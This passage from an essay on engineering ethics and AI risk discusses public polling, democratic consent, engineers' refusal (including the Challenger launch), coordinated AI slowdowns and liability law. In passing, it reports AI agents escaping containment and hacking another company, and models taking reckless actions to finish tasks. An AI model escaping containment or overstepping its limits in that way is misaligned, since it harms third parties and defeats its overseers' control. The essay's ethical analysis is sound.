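Polling fits this pattern fairly well. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll of 2,545 adults that it conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos in October. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, but 50% said it was good for them personally. The gap between the personal and societal ratings was larger a year earlier, in a poll of voters reported in Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025), where 50% thought AI was good in day-to-day life and only 37% thought it was good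 for society.

Most of the dangers people named to ABC News are ones an individual cannot escape by cancelling an AI subscription. 73% saw a high risk that secure computers would be hacked, and 65% saw a high risk that many jobs would be lost. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, about the same share as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

### What polls cannot settle

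Polls are good evidence against the claim that the public has accepted AI's risks, but much weaker evidence about what anyone should do, partly because the answers depend so much on the choices offered. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the most popular answer was the tech industry itself (28%), ahead of state governments and Congress. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside both government and industry, an answer that does not appear among the Fox results.

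AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows the effect within a single poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves some suspicion. When the alternative was a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to ban it. When the alternative included required safeguards, more voters preferred that to the ban. Voters also preferred required safeguards to leaving companies unregulated and placing all responsibility on users, a policy that resembles a transfer argument.

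People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, and few polls mention the delayed medicines or lost income that a slowdown would cause. The respondents are also the same people who got about half of the Rutgers quiz right. If they know too little for their purchases to count as informed consent, their poll answers can't count as informed refusal either. Even a well-informed majority could be wrong about whether a risk is acceptable.

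### Consent through democratic government

If consumers can't consent on everyone's behalf, perhaps voters can. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that AI companies owe the public something like this. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They refuse, naturally, but at least he asked. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom he believes advanced AI could kill. (How small such a risk would have to be is a separate question.)

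Like Hansson, Häggström thinks that individual vetoes would put an end to large projects. He therefore considers the medical model of consent unsuitable for such projects and does not conclude that Altman needs everybody's permission.

He still thinks companies need democratically legitimate consent from the whole population. He believes this holds even if no catastrophe happens, because success would disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

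Less than two weeks before the November 2026 elections, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* that AI and data centres had become important topics in several American races, including those for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. But a vote against data centres may have little to do with AI risk. Quinnipiac University found that 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

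Häggström's requirement of a well-informed electorate may be too strict, since voters are rarely well informed about anything technical. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Slightly more than half the voters said no, and the plant never opened. Most of them can't have understood reactor physics, but they knew which plant they were voting on, and their refusal counted. A narrow yes would have had a fair claim to bind those who voted no. All the Austrians who voted no presumably wanted electricity, which shows how little demand for a product reveals about consent to a particular way of making it.

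A defender of the transfer argument can reply that no referendum is necessary, because people elect governments to make these decisions for them. Governments permit companies to build advanced AI, and some promote it. President Trump, whom Americans elected, has opposed slowing its development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Similarly, passengers do not complain that regulators approve new types of aircraft without a public vote.

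This reply is serious, and polls alone do not refute it. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, but a government can have the authority to do unpopular things. People who hate a tax still have to pay it. If an elected body examined a risk from AI and decided the benefits justified it, its decision would carry moral weight even for people who disagreed, and the body would share responsibility for the result.

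The comparison with aircraft also shows where the reply falls short. An aviation regulator checks a particular design against published safety requirements and can refuse to approve it, whereas a government that has merely not prohibited a model has made no comparable decision. Khlaaf and West complained that no legislature had agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI. ABC News reports that Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. A government that leaves companies to police themselves is responsible for that choice, but it has handed the decision about how much risk to accept back to the people who stand to profit.

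An election also gives consent only for the people who can vote in it. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Other governments can regulate which AI products companies sell in their countries, and might consent in that way to local risks such as bad medical advice. They cannot stop a company from training a model in California, although their citizens would share the consequences if Häggström's worst case came true.

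## Can engineers refuse to create the risk?

People who have not consented to a risk would still be safe from it if engineers declined to create it. A common reply is that engineers can't refuse, which can mean three different things:

- Engineering always involves some risk, so an engineer who refused every risk would build nothing.
- A single engineer lacks the power to stop a project, because the employer decides and somebody else will do the work.
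- Engineers cannot disown responsibility for a risk that their own work creates, whatever the public wants.

Engineering cannot be free of risk, and individual engineers have little power. Both points support the argument that responsibility transfers to the public, since it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. But if engineers cannot give up responsibility for their own work, they cannot pass it to the public either.

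### Building nothing also has victims

Suppose dirty drinking water kills five people a year in a town. A treatment plant would prevent these deaths, but it would store chlorine, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that kills 20 people, or 0.02 expected deaths a year. An engineer who refuses to build the plant because it might leak avoids any part in causing a leak, but about five more people die each year than if the plant were built.

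This is a good reason to think that engineers may create some risks, and sometimes should. But it does not make the public responsible for the leak. The plant is justified because it saves lives, and it would save them even if the town had never asked for it. The argument also does not justify building the plant without a leak alarm.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, mentions airbags, which protect people in crashes but can injure those who sit too close to them, as very short people often have to. Coeckelbergh thinks engineers need "moral imagination" as well as the judgment that airbags make the roads safer overall. Moral imagination includes inventing options that nobody has offered them, and an airbag that inflates more gently for a small driver would be one such option.

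### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that refusing would change nothing. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find this hard to answer. But a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else can always be found to do that job too.

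Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help much. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else is ready to take the job. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, no extra weapons would result, so the answer is the same as before.

Glover himself replies that a refusal has side effects. The scientist could do something more useful elsewhere, while the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. Colleagues who value his opinion will find the work more respectable if he accepts and slightly less so if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite. Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects how many others choose the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling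 it. One resignation may have little effect by itself but still help to prompt others.

Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offers might do more good by taking the job. Glover has little sympathy for someone who would refuse even then, just to avoid taking part himself, when other people would suffer as a result.

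Engineers on a large project can also say that their own share is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

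Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. If so, an engineer who takes a well-paid job that her colleagues turned down on principle may be treating them unfairly, even if her acceptance changes nothing.

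Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses the arms trade's version of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, and the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point" because they could have bought the gas elsewhere. Christensen replies that sellers rarely know that a sale makes no difference. Other suppliers might charge more or have less to sell, and an extra seller can lower the price so that the buyer gets more weapons. An engineer who says that someone else will do the work is also making a prediction, often without checking it.

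Even if an engineer correctly predicts that someone else would do the work, doing it may still be wrong. Christensen cites the philosopher Victor Tadros, who imagines a soldier about to kill a villager. The soldier offers Jim jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but Jim surely does wrong if he accepts. Replaceability therefore affects how much a refusal would achieve, but has much less effect on who is to blame for the act.

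### A careless substitute

The excuse that someone else would do the job is strongest when that person would do more harm. Suppose a company will build a chemical plant and asks an engineer whose design would have a 1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Her likely substitute is careless, and his design would have a 3% chance of the same accident. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 if she accepts the job and 1.5 if he gets it.

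Her refusal might also stop the plant. If the probability of that is q, the expected number of deaths after a refusal is (1 − q) × 1.5, which is below 0.5 only if q is more than two thirds. One engineer's refusal will rarely be that likely to stop a plant, so if the plant is otherwise worth building, she should probably take the job.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) defends this kind of reasoning. He cites the historical example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a substitute would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

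MacAskill also discusses George, a character invented by Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he refuses, a more zealous person will take it. Williams thought George's integrity still gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill accepts this for George but replies that many people have no such deep commitment against the work in question.

Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing oneself with one's direct substitute is too simple, because refusing a job sets off a chain of replacements. If a careless engineer leaves another plant to take the job, a better engineer may replace him there.

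An engineer who accepts a job because she would be more careful than the alternative gives others a reason to hold her to that standard. She can't excuse leaving out a valve by saying that another engineer would have left out two. She may also be wrong about being more careful, since every candidate may believe that the others are less careful, and some of them must then be mistaken.

### When each entrant speeds up the others

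Someone who refuses a job leaves it open to one other person, but a new company usually adds to those already in the market, because the number of companies isn't fixed.

Suppose three companies are developing the same technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. A fourth company joins them, reasoning that the technology is coming anyway and that its own risk would be only 3%. But its arrival makes the other three cut their testing short, which raises their risk to 6% each. The chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.94³ × 0.97, or about 19.4%.

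Even if the newcomer's product were perfectly safe, the total would rise to 16.9%, because its rivals are hurrying. To leave the total roughly where it was, the newcomer would have to cut each rival's risk to 4%, perhaps by sharing its safety methods. All four companies can truthfully say that someone else would build the technology without them, but each still makes a disaster more likely.

### The night before the Challenger launch

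Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, at first refused to support its launch on January 28, 1986. The company built the rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On the afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and after that flight the engineers had found blackened grease between the two rings in a joint, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

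The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F in a telephone conference that evening. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

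The evidence was limited. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained the danger again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind and Thiokol approved the launch. An O-ring failed, and all seven people aboard died.

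When nobody knows the odds, the outcome can depend on which side has to prove its case. Lund later explained that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he couldn't.

The effect of a refusal depended on who refused. According to Davis in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, the Thiokol manager who had to sign the approval would do so only if Lund agreed. Given what Hardy had said, a firm "no" from Lund would very probably have stopped the launch that morning. Mason might have overruled him, but he would have had only hours to do so, with NASA waiting on the phone. Lund's refusal would not have ended the shuttle programme, since the engineers were asking for warmer weather, although a NASA manager complained that this could mean waiting until April.

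Boisjoly had no veto, and he told the Presidential Commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. His position fits the claim that individual engineers lack power much better than Lund's does. Still, the Commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and it thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. After the argument in the room failed, a call to someone above the Marshall managers might have stopped the launch, though few employees would find that call easy to make.

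The Presidential Commission concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the shuttle's faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk". The public, which knew even less about the joint than NASA's top officials did, had not accepted that risk. Its enthusiasm for the shuttle therefore gives little support to the transfer argument here.

### Rules that help engineers refuse

Coeckelbergh argues that outside regulation can support engineers' autonomy, by which he means their ability to make professional judgments on principles they hold as their own. A legal requirement can help an engineer resist her managers, and he calls such regulation the engineer's "ethical life jacket". But he sees some truth in the common assumption that more regulation means less autonomy, because engineers who only follow detailed rules may treat safety as paperwork.

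He compares two styles of regulation. A prescriptive rule might require a firewall every six metres, which is easy to check but may suit some ships badly. A goal-setting rule lets engineers choose the means, but they must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, for instance in a written argument called a safety case. This gives engineers more freedom but also more uncertainty, because the regulator may not accept their argument.

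A goal-setting rule would have helped Lund, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But such a rule is useless if a manager can waive it. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage. The Marshall manager who imposed it then waived it six times in a row before Challenger flew.

Coeckelbergh does not think regulation relieves engineers of responsibility. Like Davis, he denies that sharing responsibility reduces it, and he adds that society's share includes supporting engineers in their decisions. So although he accepts that managers and clients heavily constrain engineers, he denies that engineers can disown their work.

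### AI companies that would slow down together

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes his argument that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He was reacting partly to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked another company.

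Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He was not proposing to halt training.

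He also wanted other developers to join him, telling CNN that "the industry has to work together" in a clip included in *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (Bond, 2026). A developer that would slow down if others did implies that competition makes it hard to do so alone. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) names competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles to a slowdown. Antitrust authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on a pace.

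Despite these obstacles, a company may still be able to slow down by itself. OpenAI had already said in August that it was temporarily slowing the development of its most advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal training over safety concerns. Its top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

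OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". By that standard, competition would not excuse recklessness at OpenAI either.

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, describes other leaders who bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If they are right, they have even less of an excuse, because a company that can make its models safe alone does not need to wait for its rivals.

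The excuse probably works better for a permanent stop than for a pause of a few months. In the invented four-company case, the newcomer's departure would cut the chance of a disaster from 19.4% to 14.3% if the others relaxed again, and to 16.9% if they kept hurrying. A company can reply that it makes its rivals more careful, so the industry would be more dangerous without it. Sceptics have dismissed AI executives' warnings as attempts to look like the best stewards of the technology. But some evidence supports the reply, since Altman promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Amodei proposed it.

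Competition is a different excuse from public demand, whether or not it is a good one. A company that hurries to keep up is responding to its rivals and perhaps its investors. If that excuses the company, responsibility moves to the other companies, or to governments that could set a common pace, not to the people who use the products.

### The employee's position and the company's

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Several people who worked on safety have also resigned in recent months.

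Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, so his resignation probably had little direct effect on its models, but the side effects were much larger. His post got more than 150 million views, and The Business Times credits the resignation with helping to bring anxiety about AI into the mainstream. Glover thought a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but that most people attract far less interest. Coxon's case suggests that inside knowledge can substitute for fame, although later resignations like his will probably get less attention.

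An engineer can refuse to take part in the work, but the company decides whether it happens, how fast and with what safeguards. A typical engineer at an AI company can say with some truth that somebody else would do her job if she refused. Her employer is one of a few leading developers, and its speed partly determines how fast the others move. The company can also ask a government for a rule that applies to all of them and expect an answer. An engineer with a family to support may therefore have a fair excuse for staying at a company that has no good excuse for hurrying. She is still responsible for what she builds there, even if her share of any harm is small.

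The excuse that someone else would do the work is weaker for senior researchers, who are harder to replace. It is also weaker for large groups, because a company can replace one engineer in a week but not a thousand.

### What engineers can do short of refusing

Even when a refusal would be futile or too costly, engineers and companies have other options:

- **Objecting.** An engineer can put her reasons on record, as the petitioners did. This costs less than resigning, but it may achieve little if the managers don't need her agreement.
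- **Disclosing.** She can tell the people who make the final decision, and not only her own manager. Telling outsiders is harder because of confidentiality, which is why laws that protect whistleblowers matter.
- **Delaying.** Thiokol's engineers wanted a warmer day. Altman says that OpenAI now prepares safety cases before some training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.
- **Narrowing a release.** Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in 2026 after deciding that it posed unusual cybersecurity threats.
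- **Supporting binding rules.** Altman backs federal safety requirements and says that companies should not wait for them before improving their own practices.

Rules can take a long time to make, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But a company that says it would slow down if others did has a special reason to support a binding rule, because the rule would make the others slow down. In the four-company case, holding every company to the newcomer's 3% would reduce the chance of a disaster to about 11.5%, compared with the 14.3% the newcomer could achieve by staying out.

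## Who answers for failures that nobody could foresee?

An engineer who objects, discloses what she knows and delays a release may still cause harm that she did not foresee. One can argue simply that nobody is to blame for such harm, because blame requires that someone should at least have foreseen it. Defenders of the transfer argument can add that if engineers are blameless for unforeseen harm from a new technology, and the public wanted that technology, perhaps the public should bear the consequences.

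The career of the American engineer Thomas Midgley includes one case that fits the argument and one that doesn't. Around 1930 he helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, which seemed safer than the poisonous or flammable gases they replaced. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland did not show that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until 1974, and it is hard to see how Midgley could have found this out. But in the 1920s he had also promoted leaded petrol. Doctors had long known that lead was a poison, and it had made Midgley himself ill, so he had good reason to investigate what exhaust fumes would do to people, even if he did not already know.

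### What ignorance excuses

Ignorance excuses an engineer only if it is not itself the result of negligence. An engineer who skips a test cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it would have shown. The excuse can also stop applying as knowledge improves. A company still selling CFCs in the 1980s could not claim, as Midgley could, that nobody knew they might damage the ozone layer.

A harder problem is that people who develop new technology know that it tends to produce surprises. Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, quote the prediction, from a founding article on responsible innovation, that unforeseen impacts "will be not just possible but probable". Someone who believes this knows something relevant to her responsibility, even if she can't predict what the surprise will be.

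In *Outcome Responsibility*, Zellentin (2018) argues that responsibility for an unforeseen outcome depends partly on whether people knew they did not understand what their actions might cause. Suppose a driver is distracted by a woman in a vintage dress at a traffic light, because she looks like his long-lost love, and he causes a terrible crash. The woman took no gamble, because she understood the situation well enough to treat such an outcome as a freak accident. But people who tried geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, today would know that they did not understand the possible side effects. Zellentin thinks they would be gambling with other people's well-being and could not use their ignorance to escape responsibility for the results.

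This seems right, but it needs a limit. "Something may go wrong" is true of every new product, so it can't make every maker blameworthy for everything that follows, but it can require them to prepare. Like van de Poel, Zellentin recommends going step by step and watching for risks, and also setting money aside for people who might be harmed. An engineer who does all this is probably blameless if something unimagined happens. An engineer who does none of it is to blame for being unprepared, though not for failing to predict the particular harm.

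### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to expect surprises in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that no one designed:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see.
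- **Tight coupling.** One event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test every part, and perhaps most pairs, but not every combination under all conditions. In a loosely coupled system this may not matter much. If a university books two exams in the same hall, someone has time to find another room. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

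Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's own properties, not because they happen often. Murata (2006), in *From Challenger to Columbia*, quotes his claim that in these systems "multiple and unexpected interactions of failure are inevitable". Extra safety devices help less than one would hope, since each adds new parts and interactions.

If Perrow is right, perhaps no operator or designer deserves blame for a particular accident, but somebody still decided to build a system with these properties. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power because its worst accidents would be too severe. His theory is therefore a much better defence for operators than for the executives and officials who chose the technology, or for engineers who assured them it was safe.

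### Were the hazards really unknown?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that famous disasters were freak accidents. (The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) They argue that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. Their cases include:

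- **Silicon Valley Bank.** An internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.
- **The Boeing 737 MAX.** Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem. It argued that the subsystem had worked in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX had important differences that nobody explained to pilots.
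- **The submarine USS *Scorpion*.** The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the vessel to service sooner, and it was later lost.
- **Meta.** A former employee, Frances Haugen, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

The bank is the clearest case, because the warning was about the very thing that went wrong. The *Scorpion* is weak evidence, because the Navy never established for certain why it sank.

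Kroll and colleagues draw up a list of recurring organisational failings from cases they describe as "salient examples". That is a reasonable way to make such a list, but it can't show how often disasters follow ignored warnings. Famous disasters get long investigations, which usually turn up a warning somewhere, while nobody counts the warnings that came to nothing. If engineers at a company raise 200 serious concerns a year and one comes true, investigators will correctly report that somebody knew. But before the accident, managers had 200 warnings and no easy way to tell which one mattered.

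Some of the paper's cases also fit Perrow better. One is a model that American health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. It measured how ill people were by how much their care had cost, but less is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but failed to see that their measure concealed it, so they did not knowingly ignore a hazard. Kroll and colleagues even cite Perrow on how working parts can combine to cause a disaster.

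Perrow's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, was less of a surprise than it looks. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in writing that this could be dangerous, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Sometimes a failure seems unforeseeable only because the people who knew of the danger were not the ones who had to act. Not having the warning may excuse the operators, but it hardly excuses the company that failed to pass it on.

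Murata gives a different reason for caution, based on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Until the evening before the launch, Boisjoly had considered the O-ring joint an acceptable risk because a second ring backed up the first, though textbooks often say that the engineers knew the O-rings were dangerous. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rings, tested it and concluded each time that it was within tolerable limits. Vaughan calls this gradual widening of the limits the "normalization of deviance". Each step seemed reasonable to the people who took it, and the danger is much easier to see in hindsight.

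Murata goes further, saying that a belief isn't genuine knowledge unless its holder could demonstrate it persuasively when asked. That standard is too strict for assigning blame, because a suspicion is enough to create a duty to check. Someone who smells gas and lights a match is to blame for the explosion, even if he could not have proved that there was a leak.

Soon after the space shuttle Columbia launched in 2003, engineers saw on film that a large piece of foam had struck its left wing. They tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers, who had seen many foam strikes do no serious harm, declined the requests. The wing failed during re-entry and all seven astronauts died. NASA didn't know the wing was broken, but it had a way to learn more and didn't use it. Many disasters probably involve this kind of avoidable ignorance, which is a poor excuse.

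### Owing compensation without being to blame

Even when engineers are excused for a failure because nobody could foresee it, somebody has to bear the loss. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, by the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (2014), describes an imaginary contractor, Ed, who has promised to finish a college dormitory by August 15. Ed does everything sensibly, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather makes him late. He owes the college an apology and an explanation, and perhaps a financial penalty, although he has done nothing wrong.

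Adams explains this by saying that Ed "owns" the risk, because he chose the suppliers and the schedule, ran the whole project, and stood to profit from it. It would be unfair for him to keep the gains if things went well but leave the losses to others if they didn't. Ed was responsible from the beginning for delivering a building, not just for trying, and the payment extends that responsibility rather than punishing him.

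Ed signed a contract, but Adams thinks people can also own risks without one, such as by driving a car or running a dangerous workplace. Everyone makes careless mistakes sometimes. If a company's project makes other people's mistakes much more harmful to them, Adams thinks it is fair for the company to take on some of the loss. This is why an employer may have to compensate a worker who was hurt because he briefly stopped paying attention.

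Zellentin reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of human action. Suppose a man lights a bonfire with all reasonable care, and a gust of wind carries sparks to his neighbour's shed. He isn't to blame, but if he doesn't pay for the damage, the neighbour must. Zellentin says the man has "outcome responsibility", which is more than having caused the fire but less than being at fault for it. The man chose to act knowing that his precautions might not be enough. The careful lorry driver's regret reflects a similar connection to what he did.

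Both arguments tie liability to whoever chose and controlled the risk, which in engineering is usually the company. An employed engineer on a fixed salary did not choose the project and gains little from its success, so it would be odd to make her pay for a blameless failure.

Society should sometimes pay for harms that nobody could foresee. Zellentin warns that if innovators had to pay for every unforeseen harm, innovation could become prohibitively expensive. It would also be unfair to put the whole cost on someone who took a desperate gamble for everyone's benefit. Since the late 1980s, for example, the United States has compensated people injured by routine childhood vaccines from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. Society has taken over much of the liability for these vaccines, but it did so through a law that compensates victims and covers products a regulator had approved,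 not by inferring the transfer from parents' desire for vaccines.

### Negligence, strict liability and common use

In most accident cases, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm. If the harm was unforeseeable, the victim gets no damages.

A company that follows its industry's usual practice can still be negligent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals tested as little as it did. Kierans and colleagues also infer that voluntary AI standards can have legal effect, since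 courts may use them to decide what was reasonable.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. But strict liability does not always cover unforeseeable harm. In an English case, *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened.

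The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence US courts, also makes an exception for activities in common use. Driving is dangerous even when everyone is careful, but an injured pedestrian normally has to prove that the driver was negligent. One justification is that most people both impose this risk and benefit from it, much as in Hansson's exchange of risks. The institute extends the exception to electricity and gas supply because the wires and pipes reach almost every home, even though only a few companies run the networks.

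This exception is probably the closest the law comes to the transfer argument, because widespread use of a technology makes its suppliers less liable. But it removes only strict liability, so a power company that leaves a cable loose is still negligent, no matter how many people want electricity.

For AI, much would depend on how a court described the activity. Using a chatbot is plainly common, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A court might still compare those companies to electricity suppliers, whose product the public widely uses. The comparison would be weak for a model that a company is still testing internally, because the public isn't using it yet.

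### When nobody could have discovered the defect

A separate kind of strict liability applies to defective products. Makers have often been able to argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The European Union kept this defence in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet.

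The defence is narrower than it may sound, especially for software:

- What counts is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the maker happened to know.
- The relevant period can continue after the sale while the product is still within the maker's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may therefore be unable to rely on what was undiscoverable on launch day if researchers discover the problem a year later.
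- Makers normally escape liability if a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that separate defence if the defect came from software under their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.
- Member states may exclude the state-of-knowledge defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had already done so under the old directive.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the old directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The judge still rejected the defence, because the risk itself was known.

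A similar argument could defeat this defence for many AI developers. If a company has reported that its models sometimes take reckless actions to finish a task, it can't easily claim that such a defect was undiscoverable, even if it couldn't predict which task would trigger it. But a judge would have to decide how broadly to describe the risk. Describing it as "software has bugs" would be too broad, because then no software maker could ever use the defence.

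The directive also leaves large gaps. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not companies for their losses. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That proposal would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that a developer's fault caused their harm.

### The Hand formula and catastrophic harm

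Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It requires a precaution if the burden B of taking it is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L, or B < P × L.

Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss. The precaution is required if the probability of the loss exceeds 0.1%, because $10 million is 0.1% of $10 billion. Experts might easily disagree by more than that:

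| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Is the precaution required? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100,000 | No |
| 0.1% | $10 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $100 million | Yes |

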